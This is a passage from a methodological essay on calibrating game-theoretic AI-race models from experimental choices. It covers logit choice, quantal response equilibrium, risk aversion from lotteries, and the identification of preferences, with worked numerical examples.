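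Reactions in this range make a race somewhat worse, but they don't produce runaway escalation. Suppose players play Unsafe 50 percent of the time after a rival's Safe move and 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. If x is the long-run share of Unsafe moves, then x = 0.5 + 0.15x, which gives 59 percent. If the reaction is 7 points instead of 15, x is 54 percent. A policy that directly cut Unsafe play by 10 points would cut it by about 11 or 12 points in total once rivals had reacted to each other.

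The evidence about race position, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. If both players have just played Safe, a player who is one step ahead has about a 43 percent chance of playing Unsafe next, instead of 50 percent. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) in the regression that controls for players' first moves, and it isn't significant in the one that doesn't. Both players chose Safe in only a minority of rounds. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, and leaders are slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

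Players weren't randomly assigned to these positions, either. A player gets ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders include those who were already most inclined to play it. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations and don't show causation.

The paper suggests that players who are behind play Unsafe because they fear losing. That may be true of some players, but a simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, someone who expects to lose anyway earns an extra 1.4 units from each Unsafe move and faces no setback. In an AI race, by contrast, a lagging company that cut corners could still cause a disaster. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could make losers face the setback too and see whether players who are behind still play Unsafe.

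### The evolutionary model

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game with a population of four strategies. One always plays Safe, and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

The model first works out what each strategy earns on average against each of the others. Members of the population then compare earnings and sometimes switch. If strategy A earns Δ units more than strategy B, a B player who meets an A player adopts A with probability

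1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

The selection strength β sets how much earnings influence copying. At β = 0, the probability of copying is 50 percent whatever the strategies earn. Players also switch to a random strategy at rate μ, which keeps all four strategies in the population. The model's prediction is the long-run average share of Unsafe moves.

With strong selection (β = 2), a lead of one unit makes copying 88 percent likely, and the model predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 percent and almost never when it is 90 percent. Real players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time at the lower risk and 56 percent at the higher.

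To match the players' choices, the researchers set μ to 0.05 and found that β = 0.01 fitted best. At that value, an advantage of 50 units, or half the prize, makes copying only about 62 percent likely (1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.622). An advantage equal to the whole prize raises the probability to only 73 percent.

With selection this weak, payoffs explain little of the model's behaviour. If β were zero, all four strategies would be equally common, and half of all moves would be Unsafe because each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe swapped. The observed averages are 6 to 14 percentage points above half, and a small β is enough to move the predictions in the right direction. The researchers also chose the four strategies after seeing how people played, and the fit involves only three treatment-level figures. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model describes how people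 decide.

The size of β depends on the units of payment, so a low value is not unusual in itself. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar model to experiments with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a pot or let it grow. Their best fit was β = 0.31, but the largest payoff was only 6.4. An advantage of half the largest payoff makes copying about 73 percent likely in their model and about 65 percent likely in the race. Selection is still weaker in the race, but by much less than the two values of β suggest.

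Lenaerts and colleagues also object to using weak selection on its own to explain why people depart from theory, because it ignores how players reason about each other. In their model, players form beliefs about what the other player will do. A similar model might fit the race experiment better, since the players there evidently paid attention to their rivals.

Reading β as the speed at which companies learn from successful competitors would also be a mistake. Participants had almost no opportunity to copy success, because each played one race against one rival and never saw how other strategies performed. In *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023) warn against comparing average behaviour in an experiment with a simulation unless the simulation also matches how people change their behaviour.

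Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) measured copying directly in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. They analysed 400 people who played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds and could see what their neighbours earned. People were more likely to switch to a neighbour's choice if it had paid much better than their own. But they also often switched when all four neighbours had made the same choice as them, which left no different choice to copy. Setting β and μ in an evolutionary race model requires this kind of evidence, which the race experiment doesn't provide.

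### Earlier races for patents

Economists have run paid race experiments for more than two decades, usually about patents. Players decide how much to spend on research, and spending more brings them closer to the prize. These games have no safety choice, but they are still useful for checking whether people who fall behind generally speed up.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 races in a laboratory. In each round, a player could spend nothing, make a small investment worth 1 point of progress, or a costlier one worth 2. If both players invested, each gained an extra point from the other's research. The first to reach 16 points won. Kassab and Xie gave some players a head start, so, unlike in the AI race experiment, a player's initial position didn't depend on their earlier choices.

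Players who were behind invested the least, at 0.84 points per round in long races and 0.96 in short ones, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and 1.7 for tied players. Those who started ahead won roughly 95 percent of the time. These results suggest that people who fall behind tend to give up.

Different incentives can explain much of the contrast between the patent race and the AI race. A follower in the patent race has to pay to catch up and gets nothing back if the attempt fails, while a follower in the AI race earns more by going fast and risks a setback only if the attempt succeeds. Modellers therefore can't assume as a general rule that people speed up when they fall behind, because it depends on what catching up costs and who suffers if it goes wrong.

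An older experiment, reported in Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), gave a different result again. It tested a well-known theory of patent races, which predicts that leaders will invest more than followers. Leaders did so only when followers were far behind. The effect of the gap between players mostly differed from the theory's predictions, and Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

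Experience may also affect players' choices. Kassab and Xie had each person play ten races, and differences in investment between leaders, followers and tied players mostly grew in the second half of a session, as the theory predicts. Participants in the AI race experiment played only once, so some of their apparent randomness could be confusion that would fade with practice. The people who run AI companies have had years to think about their race, but they can't practice by repeating it.

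Every player in the AI race experiment had one rival and the same prize, so none of its comparisons varies how competitive the race is. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which players invested in research to move ahead of a rival. It varied competition by changing how much profit two players at the same level could keep. When level players kept less, they invested more to get ahead. But players who were behind invested less, especially if the game was likely to end soon, because catching up had become less valuable. A similar change to the AI race, such as giving the runner-up part of the prize, would test directly whether competition makes people develop AI less safely.

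The AI race experiment is most useful for calibrating reactions to a rival. Players responded to their rival's last move, and a modeller could make simulated companies do the same, with the size of the response within the range the two regressions suggest. This matters most in models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, where the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. The experiment does not provide an estimate of risk aversion that a modeller could transfer from the lottery to the race.

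The players' similar behaviour at 60 and 90 percent maximum risk is a further problem for models with sharp cut-offs. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, found the same kind of insensitivity in research races with several prizes. In theory, small changes in the parameters determined whether rivals would keep competing or one would settle into a permanent lead, but real players' strategies changed far less.

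Breitmoser and colleagues could explain most of their results by assuming that players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Under that assumption, the probability of a choice changes gradually around a cut-off, rather than the choice reversing abruptly. A modeller must therefore estimate choice precision, λ, along with the players' preferences. Fernández Domingos and Han plan to release their round-by-round data, which would let other researchers try this estimation on the AI race.

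## Turning choices into parameter estimates

To estimate a parameter from choices, a modeller starts with what players chose and looks for the payoffs that would make those choices likely. This reverses the usual order in game-theoretic models, which start with payoffs and end with a prediction or advice. For example, *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (Colbert, Kott and Knachel, 2018) starts with the costs and success rates of cyberattacks and defences and works out which plans the players of a tabletop game should prefer.

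### The logit choice model

A logit choice model allows for imperfect choices by adding a random amount to the payoff of each option and assuming that the player picks the higher total. The random amounts stand for everything the modeller can't see, such as slips, moods and private reasons. Let Δ be Unsafe's payoff advantage over Safe. If the difference between the two random amounts follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails, then

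P(Unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ)).

Here λ is choice precision. At λ = 0, players choose at random. When λΔ is 1, they choose Unsafe 73 percent of the time, and when it is 3, 95 percent of the time. If Safe has the higher payoff, Δ is negative and they choose Unsafe less than half the time.

The simple decision rule shows how to estimate an unknown payoff this way. In that example, the payoff advantage of going fast is 0.13V − 0.17D when a fast win has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster, and 0.20V − 0.10D when the chance is 20 percent. Multiplying V and D by ten and dividing λ by ten would leave every choice probability unchanged, so the modeller can set V to 1, measure D relative to it, and estimate only D and λ.

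Suppose ten players face each situation, and four go fast at the higher risk and six at the lower. For any values of D and λ, the formula gives the probability of each player's choice, and multiplying all 20 probabilities gives the likelihood. The best estimates are the values with the highest likelihood, here D = 1.22 and λ = 5.2. These values make the observed choices about twice as probable as D = 0.5 does at the same λ, so 20 choices are only weak evidence against the lower value. With 200 choices in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 800.

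The modeller needs choices from both situations. If players had faced only the 30 percent risk, D = 1 with λ = 10 and D = 5 with λ = 0.56 would explain the four fast choices equally well. Varying the risk lets the modeller estimate the two parameters separately. The same estimates imply that 23 percent of players would go fast if a fast win went wrong 40 percent of the time, which the modeller could test by running that version.

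### Risk aversion from one gamble

The six gambles in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment come from a method called the Eckel–Grossman task. To turn a player's pick into a value of γ, a modeller needs a formula for how much a person values an amount of money x. A common one is

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with u(x) = ln x when γ = 1. The higher γ is, the faster the value of an extra unit falls as a person gets richer. The player should choose the gamble with the highest average u.

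This is easy to check by hand at γ = 1, where comparing average logarithms gives the same ranking as comparing the products of the two outcomes. Gamble 3 pays 20 or 44, for a product of 880. The product is 864 for gamble 2, 832 for gamble 4, and lower still for the other three. A player with γ = 1 should therefore pick gamble 3.

To find the full range of γ for gamble 3, the modeller looks for the points at which its neighbours become equally good. Gambles 3 and 4 are equally good when

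20^(1−γ) + 44^(1−γ) = 16^(1−γ) + 52^(1−γ).

At γ = 0.5, the left side is 11.11 and the right side is 11.21, so gamble 4 is better. At γ = 1, gamble 3 is better, so the boundary lies between these values. Solving numerically gives about 0.71. The other boundaries come from the same calculation.

| Gamble | Possible payoffs | Average | Best choice if γ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 or 28 | 28 | above 3.46 |
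| 2 | 24 or 36 | 30 | 1.16 to 3.46 |
| 3 | 20 or 44 | 32 | 0.71 to 1.16 |
| 4 | 16 or 52 | 34 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 5 | 12 or 60 | 36 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 or 70 | 36 | below 0 |

The typical player's choice of gamble 3 implies a γ between 0.71 and 1.16. But in the version of the race with a 10 percent maximum risk, the most common choice was gamble 1, which implies a γ above 3.46.

These ranges assume that players make no mistakes, but mistakes in this task cost very little. For a player with γ = 0.5, choosing gamble 3 over gamble 4 is like giving up about 0.6 units for certain, or just over a penny. A player who doesn't care about a penny could easily land in the wrong row.

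The numbers also cause trouble when a modeller puts them into the race. Suppose the rival always plays Unsafe and the race lasts nine rounds. Always playing Safe then earns a certain 5.4 units, while always playing Unsafe earns 68 units or, after a setback, nothing. For γ below 1, Unsafe is the better choice if the maximum risk is below

1 − (5.4/68)^(1−γ).

This cut-off is 92 percent for a risk-neutral player but only 52 percent at γ = 0.71. At γ = 1 and above, ending up with nothing has a utility of minus infinity, so the player should never risk it. The typical player should therefore have played Safe at both 60 and 90 percent, but real players chose Unsafe more than half the time at both levels.

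One possible reason is that players didn't think of the worst outcome as leaving them with nothing. They all expected a fixed payment of £2, which is worth 100 units. If we add 100 units to every outcome, choosing gamble 3 implies a γ between about 3.1 and 5.1, and the cut-off in the race rises to around 80 percent. The typical player should then play Unsafe at 60 percent and Safe at 90. A modeller who borrows a value of γ estimated from a lottery should therefore also check what was counted as a player's wealth.

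### Choice precision in the race experiment

The race itself can provide an estimate of λ. The following calculation illustrates how, but it is too simple to be a serious model of the experiment. It assumes that each player chooses once between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe, expects the rival to always play Unsafe, and cares only about average earnings. It also treats the share of Unsafe moves as the share of players who chose to always play Unsafe.

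At a 10 percent maximum risk, Δ is 61.2 − 5.4 = 55.8 units, and players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Rearranging the logit formula gives

λ = ln(0.640/0.360) / 55.8 ≈ 0.0103 per unit.

At this level of precision, a player whose Unsafe option paid £2 more than the Safe one would still choose Safe about a quarter of the time. The estimate is close to the β of 0.01 that Fernández Domingos and Han found for their evolutionary model. The two formulas have the same form, but β governs copying within a population, while λ describes a player's own choice.

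With λ fixed at 0.0103, the formula predicts the other two versions of the experiment without any further fitting.

| Maximum risk | Δ | Predicted share of Unsafe | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.8 | 0.640 (fitted) | 0.640 |
| 60% | 21.8 | 0.556 | 0.558 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.504 | 0.564 |

The match in the first row is not evidence for the model, because we can choose λ to match any single share above one half. The other rows do test the model, because its predictions for them could have been wrong. They also resemble the intended use of a race model, predicting behaviour under conditions nobody has observed yet. Fitting λ to all three shares at once would give a compromise value and might hide where the model goes wrong.

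The model's prediction is almost exact at 60 percent but 6 percentage points too low at 90 percent. That is barely better than assuming that players flip a coin, which would be 6.4 points too low. No other value of λ fixes this, because matching the share at 90 percent would take a λ of about 0.18, which implies that 98 percent of players would choose Unsafe at 60 percent and almost everyone would at 10 percent.

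Adding a constant to λΔ, to represent a taste for playing Unsafe whatever it pays, barely changes the prediction for the 90 percent version. When the modeller fits λ and the constant to the 10 and 60 percent versions, the prediction rises only from 0.504 to 0.507. Either something else kept players choosing Unsafe when it had almost no payoff advantage, or the simplified payoffs are wrong. The match at 60 percent could also be partly luck, given the differences between the groups of players.

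### Allowing for the rival's noise

The calculation above is inconsistent because it assumes that the rival always plays Unsafe but predicts that players in the rival's position do so only 50 to 64 percent of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a solution concept that removes this kind of inconsistency. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones, and they correctly anticipate how often the others choose each option.

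In the race, let x be the probability that a player chooses always-Unsafe. Unsafe's advantage is then an average over the two kinds of rival, weighted by x. At a 60 percent maximum risk, Unsafe earns 21.8 units more than Safe against an Unsafe rival and 10.4 units less against a Safe one, so the equilibrium is the x that solves

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(21.8x − 10.4(1 − x)))).

Refitting λ to the 10 percent version gives 0.0107, almost the same as before. The equations for 60 and 90 percent then give x values of 0.517 and 0.431. The observed shares were 0.558 and 0.564, so the consistent model does worse than the inconsistent one in both cases. At 90 percent, it predicts that most players will choose Safe. This may be because the model allows only two strategies, whereas a cautious player can also lose on purpose while playing Unsafe in most rounds.

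Modellers can also use quantal response equilibrium to choose between equilibria in race models. At 60 percent, players who never made mistakes could settle on both playing Safe or both playing Unsafe. If the modeller starts from random play and gradually raises λ, the solution moves towards both playing Unsafe. At 90 percent, the same procedure moves it towards both playing Safe. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that, with the logit version, this procedure selects a single equilibrium in almost all games.

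McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted their model to data from a variety of experiments, and its good fit to such data helped make it popular. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any one-shot game if the modeller is free to choose the distribution of the noise. A good fit alone is therefore weak evidence for the model. The logit version with a single λ is much less flexible. With two options, for instance, it can't predict that players will choose the worse one more than half the time. Keeping the same λ across treatments restricts it further, which is why it could fit poorly in the comparison at 60 and 90 percent.

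### Pooling players

So far, we have assumed that every player has the same λ. People differ, but estimating a separate λ for each player from a handful of choices gives absurd results. If a player chose Unsafe in all eight rounds and Unsafe always paid more, the maximum-likelihood estimate of λ is infinite.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between estimating each player's value separately and assuming that all players share one value. It assumes that the players' values come from a group distribution, and it estimates the average and spread of that distribution together with the individual values. The more choices a player has made, the closer the estimate is to that player's own record rather than the group average. Suppose the group plays Unsafe 58 percent of the time on average, and players' true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For a player who chose Unsafe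 in all eight rounds, a reasonable estimate of the true rate is about 76 percent. If the player had chosen Unsafe in all of 32 rounds, the estimate would be about 89 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression is a simple hierarchical model, although it pools pairs instead of individuals. The estimated spread between pairs is large. If an average pair has a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe in some situation, about two thirds of pairs have a chance between 31 and 69 percent. A race model in which every company is equally cautious would leave out this variation, which could matter if a single reckless company is enough to cause a disaster.

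Pooling would be even more useful for role-played games, where each team makes only five to seven research allocations. The model could have one layer for teams and another for sessions, so that one unusually hostile group didn't distort the overall estimate. However, a hierarchical model estimates the average for the people who played, so pooling can't bring estimates from online participants any closer to the preferences of a chief executive.

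### Estimating states' payoffs from real crises

Political scientists have used the same approach on governments, with data from real crises. *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict* (Signorino, 1999) showed that an ordinary logit regression of war on features of the two states, such as their military strength, can be badly misleading because each state chooses with the other's response in mind. If a state becomes stronger and its opponents start giving in to its threats, it will fight fewer wars. A researcher might then conclude from the regression that strong states dislike war, even though they would lose less by fighting than weaker states would.

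Signorino simulated crises with known payoffs and found that ordinary logit gave misleading results. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) later described some of its conclusions as the opposite of the truth. Signorino instead wrote down the sequence of moves and added noise to the payoffs at each decision. When he applied this method to Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman's well-known 1992 model of war, he found at best modest support for the model.

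Lewis and Schultz (2003), in *Revealing Preferences*, developed another estimator for a simple crisis game. State A either leaves the status quo alone or threatens state B. If A threatens, B concedes or resists, and if B resists, A backs down or fights. Bas, Signorino and Whang (2013), in *Knowing One's Future Preferences*, describe data from 1919 to 1931 that Lewis and Schultz used for this game in a later study. A made no threat in 2,094 of the 2,187 observations. The other 93 were crises, of which 44 ended with B conceding, 12 with A backing down and 37 with a fight.

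When B resisted, A fought in 37 of 49 cases, or 76 percent. If every state faces the same average payoffs and the noise is normal and independent across decisions, A's average payoff from fighting must be about one standard deviation of noise higher than its payoff from backing down. B resisted in 49 of 93 crises, or 53 percent, so on average it must have been nearly indifferent between resisting and conceding. But the value of resisting depends on both B's payoff from a fight and its payoff if A backs down. B may have dreaded war and gained a lot when A backed down, or it may have cared little about either. Both possibilities fit the same counts, and observing more crises with the same proportions wouldn't show which is right.

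Lewis and Schultz conclude that a researcher generally needs several restrictions to identify the payoffs. In the application by Bas and colleagues, many of these restrictions concern which facts can affect which payoff. For example, A's level of democracy affects its payoffs from backing down and fighting, but not its payoff when B concedes. Alliances and a shared border affect the payoffs from a concession but not those from a fight. These simplifications are plausible, but they come from theory, not from the data. A modeller of AI races would have to make similar ones, such as assuming that a lab's cash reserves affect how fast it can go but not how much it values winning.

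Researchers also have to decide how much each state knows about its own future preferences. Signorino's method adds independent noise to every decision, so B learns nothing from a threat about whether A will eventually fight. Lewis and Schultz assume that A knows its payoffs from the start, so a threat can signal resolve. Bas and colleagues developed a model that covers both assumptions and everything in between, using a parameter ρ for the correlation between A's private preferences at its two decisions. This correlation is 0 under Signorino's assumption and 1 under Lewis and Schultz's. Researchers face the same decision in a race model when a lab pauses and its rival has to judge whether the lab will keep to the pause.

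It can be hard to tell which assumption produced a result. Lewis and Schultz attributed the differences between their estimator and Signorino's to signalling, but Wand (2006), in *Comparing models of strategic choice*, found that they came from assumptions about how states' private payoffs vary.

When such methods work, they can correct a natural misreading of behaviour. One example concerns audience costs, the political penalty a leader faces at home for making a threat and then backing down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated these costs for each country from interstate disputes and found that higher costs encourage a country to start disputes. Such a country has more reason to stand firm, so its opponent is more likely to give in. Someone who looked only at how often countries start disputes might wrongly infer that those starting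 many have low audience costs, since they risk having to back down so often.

More data doesn't always fix the estimates when a game can have more than one equilibrium. Jo's *Nonuniqueness of the Equilibrium in Lewis and Schultz's Model* showed that their game can have several, although Lewis and Schultz had claimed that its equilibrium is always unique. One set of payoffs can then imply several probabilities for the same choice, so the likelihood is no longer well defined. In *Estimating signaling games in international relations*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2019) tested the usual techniques on simulated crises and found that they often failed to recover the true parameters, however large the sample. This happened even when the game that generated the data had only one equilibrium, because the search for the best parameter values passes through values that produce several. The paper proposed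 three estimators that did better. Fitting Fudenberg and Koh's race model to players' choices would probably require a similar estimator, since racing and a safe pace are both equilibria in the model's middle region.

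## Why the same choice fits different preferences

A parameter is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it down to one value. State B's dread of war in the interstate crises was not identified, because very different payoffs would have produced the same proportions of concessions and fights. Players' choices in AI games can fail to identify a parameter in several ways. A larger sample doesn't help, but a better design often can.

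### Values and beliefs

In the simple decision rule, an actor goes fast if 0.13V is more than 0.17D. Doubling both V and D doesn't change the choice, so a choice shows whether D/V is above or below 0.76 but not how large V or D is.

This is harmless if a modeller only wants to predict the next choice between fast and slow, but it matters once a policy adds a monetary cost. Suppose that Lab A values winning at $2 billion and puts the cost of a disaster at $1 billion, while Lab B's figures are $200 billion and $100 billion. Both go fast. Lab A gains $90 million on average by doing so and Lab B gains $9 billion, so a $1 billion fine for going fast would stop only Lab A. An observer could also learn something about the size of the labs' stakes from their reactions to the fine, but not from their earlier choices.

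Beliefs cause more trouble, because they can stand in for values. If an actor believes that a fast win goes wrong with probability r, and the other numbers stay the same, the cut-off for D/V is

(0.34 − 0.7r) / (0.7r − 0.04).

Lowering r from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the cut-off from 0.76 to 2. An actor who thinks a disaster is 1.5 times as bad as a safe win is good (D/V = 1.5) will therefore go fast if it believes the risk is 20 percent. An observer who assumes the actor believes 30 percent will conclude that D/V is below 0.76, which is about half the true value or less. At r = 0.1 the cut-off is 9. If the actor believes r is below about 6 percent, going fast carries less total risk of disaster than going slow, so it would go fast however bad it thinks a disaster would be.

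### Risk tolerance and beliefs about the rival

The paid race experiment removes some of this uncertainty, because the instructions gave the maximum risk of a setback and the screen showed players their accumulated risk. But players still had to guess what their rival would do, and the same choice fits very different values of γ, or risk aversion, depending on that guess.

This example uses the version with a 60 percent maximum risk, with the length fixed at nine rounds. We assume that a player chooses between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe, and values x units at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), as in the lottery calculation.

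If the player expects a Safe rival, playing Safe earns 59 units for certain. Playing Unsafe earns 121.6 units with a probability of 40 percent and otherwise nothing. For γ below 1, Unsafe is better if

0.4 × 121.6^(1−γ) > 59^(1−γ).

Taking logarithms gives 1 − γ > ln(2.5) / ln(121.6/59) = 0.916/0.723 = 1.27, so γ must be below about −0.27, which means that only a player who likes risk would play Unsafe.

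If the player expects an Unsafe rival, Safe gives 5.4 units for certain and Unsafe gives a 40 percent chance of 68. The same steps give 1 − γ > 0.916/2.533 = 0.36, so the player prefers Unsafe if γ is below about 0.64. Many risk-averse players would now play Unsafe too. For a player who thinks the two kinds of rival are equally likely, the cut-off is about 0.21.

The same calculation for the other versions of the experiment gives the following cut-offs.

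| Maximum risk | Unsafe is better against a Safe rival if γ is below | Unsafe is better against an Unsafe rival if γ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 60% | −0.27 | 0.64 |
| 90% | −2.18 | 0.09 |

At 10 percent, beliefs about the rival hardly matter, so a player's choice is fairly clean evidence about γ, but it only separates players with γ above roughly 0.9 from those below. At 60 and 90 percent, a modeller who doesn't know what players expected can learn much less.

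Fernández Domingos and Han asked players whether they had expected their rival to play Safe or Unsafe more often. But they asked after the race, when players already knew what the rival had done, and they are leaving the free-text answers out of the public dataset. Players' beliefs about the length of the race may also have been wrong, because the instructions mistakenly gave the average as 10 rounds instead of nine. Using 10 rounds changes the cut-offs at 60 percent only slightly, to −0.26 and 0.63.

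All the cut-offs in the table are below 1 because ending up with nothing is infinitely bad at any higher γ. At γ = 2, for example, utility is −1/x, which falls without limit as x approaches zero. Such a player would give up a near-certain 68 units to protect 5.4 units, or 11 pence, from a one-in-a-million risk, which is hard to believe for so small a sum.

Counting the £2 participation fee, as in the lottery calculation, makes all the utilities finite. It also moves the cut-offs at 60 percent from −0.27 and 0.64 to about −0.9 and 10.6. The upper cut-off is so high because a player who expects an Unsafe rival has only 5.4 units to lose on top of the fee. Such a player could therefore choose Unsafe with almost any degree of risk aversion.

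Beliefs about the rival also affect the logit predictions. In the earlier calculation, everyone expected an Unsafe rival. If everyone expects a Safe rival instead, Unsafe's advantage in the 10 percent version is 50.4 units, which gives a choice precision λ of 0.0114. Unsafe then earns 10.4 units less than Safe at 60 percent and 46.8 less at 90, so the predicted share of Unsafe play falls from 0.556 to 0.47 at 60 percent and from 0.504 to 0.37 at 90.

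A modeller who assumed Safe rivals would find that players chose Unsafe 9 and 19 percentage points more often than predicted. The modeller might attribute this to a love of risk when some players chose Unsafe because they expected their rival to do so. However, beliefs about the rival can't explain the whole gap in this model, because the prediction at 90 percent was too low even assuming an Unsafe rival.

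Noise in a choice model can make players' preferences ambiguous even when the modeller knows what they believe. Apesteguia and Ballester's *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* shows that in standard models, the chance of choosing the safer option doesn't always rise with risk aversion. Suppose a player chooses between two gambles from the race experiment, 28 units for certain or an equal chance of 20 or 44, and λ is set so that a player with γ = 2 takes the sure amount 66 percent of the time. At the same λ, a player with γ = 4 takes it only 50 percent of the time, because raising γ shrinks all the utility differences and noise then largely determines the choice. A share of 55 percent, for example, would fit two values of γ at that λ. Putting the randomness in γ instead of in the payoffs avoids the problem for choices like this one.

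### Prizes that the designer assigns

Experimental economists pay players so that the designer controls how much each outcome is worth to them. Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, set out the theory behind this practice, which he called induced value. If people always prefer more money to less, an experimenter can make winning worth 100 units by paying 100 units for it. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, lists both the wish for more money and the control over individual values among his precepts for laboratory experiments. (Whether a small payment motivates players enough is a separate question.)

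Induced value is useful for testing a theory because the theory's predictions depend on payoffs that researchers usually can't observe. But it also means the experiment can't measure V for real actors. If a modeller estimated the value of winning from the race and got 100 units, this would confirm that the payments worked as intended, but it wouldn't show how much a government or an AI company would give up to be first.

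When the sizes of the prize and the risk are known, a modeller can still use choices to estimate how precisely players choose, how they react to a rival, and whether they become more careful as the risk rises. These patterns carry over to a race model more plausibly than the size of the prize does, although real decision-makers may respond differently.

Choices can also reveal values that players bring with them. Suppose a risk-neutral player enjoys coming first, even after a setback, but doesn't get that enjoyment from a tie. Against a Safe rival, at a 60 percent maximum risk, Unsafe earns 10.4 units less than Safe on average. If coming first is worth more than 10.4 units (about 21 pence) to the player, Unsafe is the better choice. So Unsafe play against a Safe rival could come from a liking for risk or a very modest liking for winning.

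### Two general results

So far, the modeller has known the form of the noise. Haile and colleagues dropped part of that assumption in their proof, mentioned earlier, that a quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a one-shot game. Their result holds if the modeller requires the noise to average zero for every option and to be either independent across options or distributed the same way for each. It doesn't hold if the modeller requires both independence and the same distribution, as in the logit model. The result also covers a single person choosing alone, and it applies to any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen.

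In a version of their construction, Unsafe again earns 10.4 units less than Safe. Each player has a 55.8 percent chance of having a private reason to like Unsafe worth 12 units, and otherwise has a private reason to dislike it worth 15.1 units. These reasons average to zero, and players choose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time, as they did in the 60 percent version. If Unsafe earned 50 units less than Safe, private reasons worth 60 and −75.7 units would produce the same share.

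The modeller therefore can't learn anything about unknown payoffs from choices in one game without restricting the noise further. Haile and colleagues point out that this matters little in experiments, where the designer sets the payoffs. It matters much more in a role-played game, where V and D are unknown.

Their main remedy is to observe several games with different payoffs and assume that the noise stays the same. Under that assumption, people can't choose an option less often when its relative payoff rises. We can check this in the race by treating the share of Unsafe moves as the share of always-Unsafe players, as before. Weighted by rivals' observed play, Unsafe's advantage is about 54 units at 10 percent risk, 8 at 60 percent and −20 at 90 percent, so Unsafe play should fall at each step. It did fall between the 10 and 60 percent risk levels, and its tiny rise between 60 and 90 percent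 is well within sampling error. The data are therefore compatible with unchanging noise, but three risk levels are not a demanding test.

The assumption that noise doesn't change may also be wrong. Haile and colleagues cite a study in which one noise distribution predicted behaviour poorly across games, possibly because noise grows with the payoffs. This would be a serious problem for anyone using a λ estimated from a £2 race to model a race worth billions.

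The problem is worse when an agent's rationality is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the agent's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is true even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so more varied games don't help.

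The proof relies on a possible planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the agent wants. A player who always plays Unsafe could want to win and be good at it, want to lose but always choose the worst action for that goal, or have no preference and click the same button out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out those absurd-sounding alternatives. Reversing both what the agent wants and how it pursues it makes the description hardly any longer, and some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is probably more complex, since it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

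The theorem applies only when the observer makes no assumption about how rational the agent is. A modeller who uses the logit formula has already made such an assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out estimating D/V from choices. But the estimate depends on that assumption, which the choices alone can't justify. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and note that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want.

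Some of these assumptions are easy to accept in a race experiment, such as that a player who has passed a comprehension test is probably not trying to lose money. It is much less clear whether a player who accepts a 90 percent risk of a setback likes the gamble or has misjudged it, and a model needs different parameters for each.

### Designs that separate the parameters

The most direct way to deal with unknown beliefs is to ask people what they believe. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that economists should measure people's expectations as probabilities instead of assuming them, because the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations.

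*Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs* (Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger, 2010) describes an experiment in which 38 players each decided whether to send $6 to a partner. Any money sent was doubled, and the partner could then send some back. The 24 players who sent the $6 thought there was a 25 percent chance of getting nothing back, while the 14 who kept it thought the chance was 48 percent. Keeping the money could therefore reflect pessimism as well as selfishness.

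The researchers wanted to estimate β, the weight players put on their own earnings, and θ, the value players placed on sending the money for other reasons, such as generosity. The possible range for θ depends on what the researchers assume about beliefs. The ranges below use the researchers' eventual estimate of β, 0.117.

| Assumption about beliefs | Possible values of θ |
|---|---|
| None | −1.07 to 1.74 |
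| Players expect at least as much back if they send the money as if they keep it | −1.07 to 1.04 |
| Players' beliefs are as they stated them | 0.569 (estimate) |

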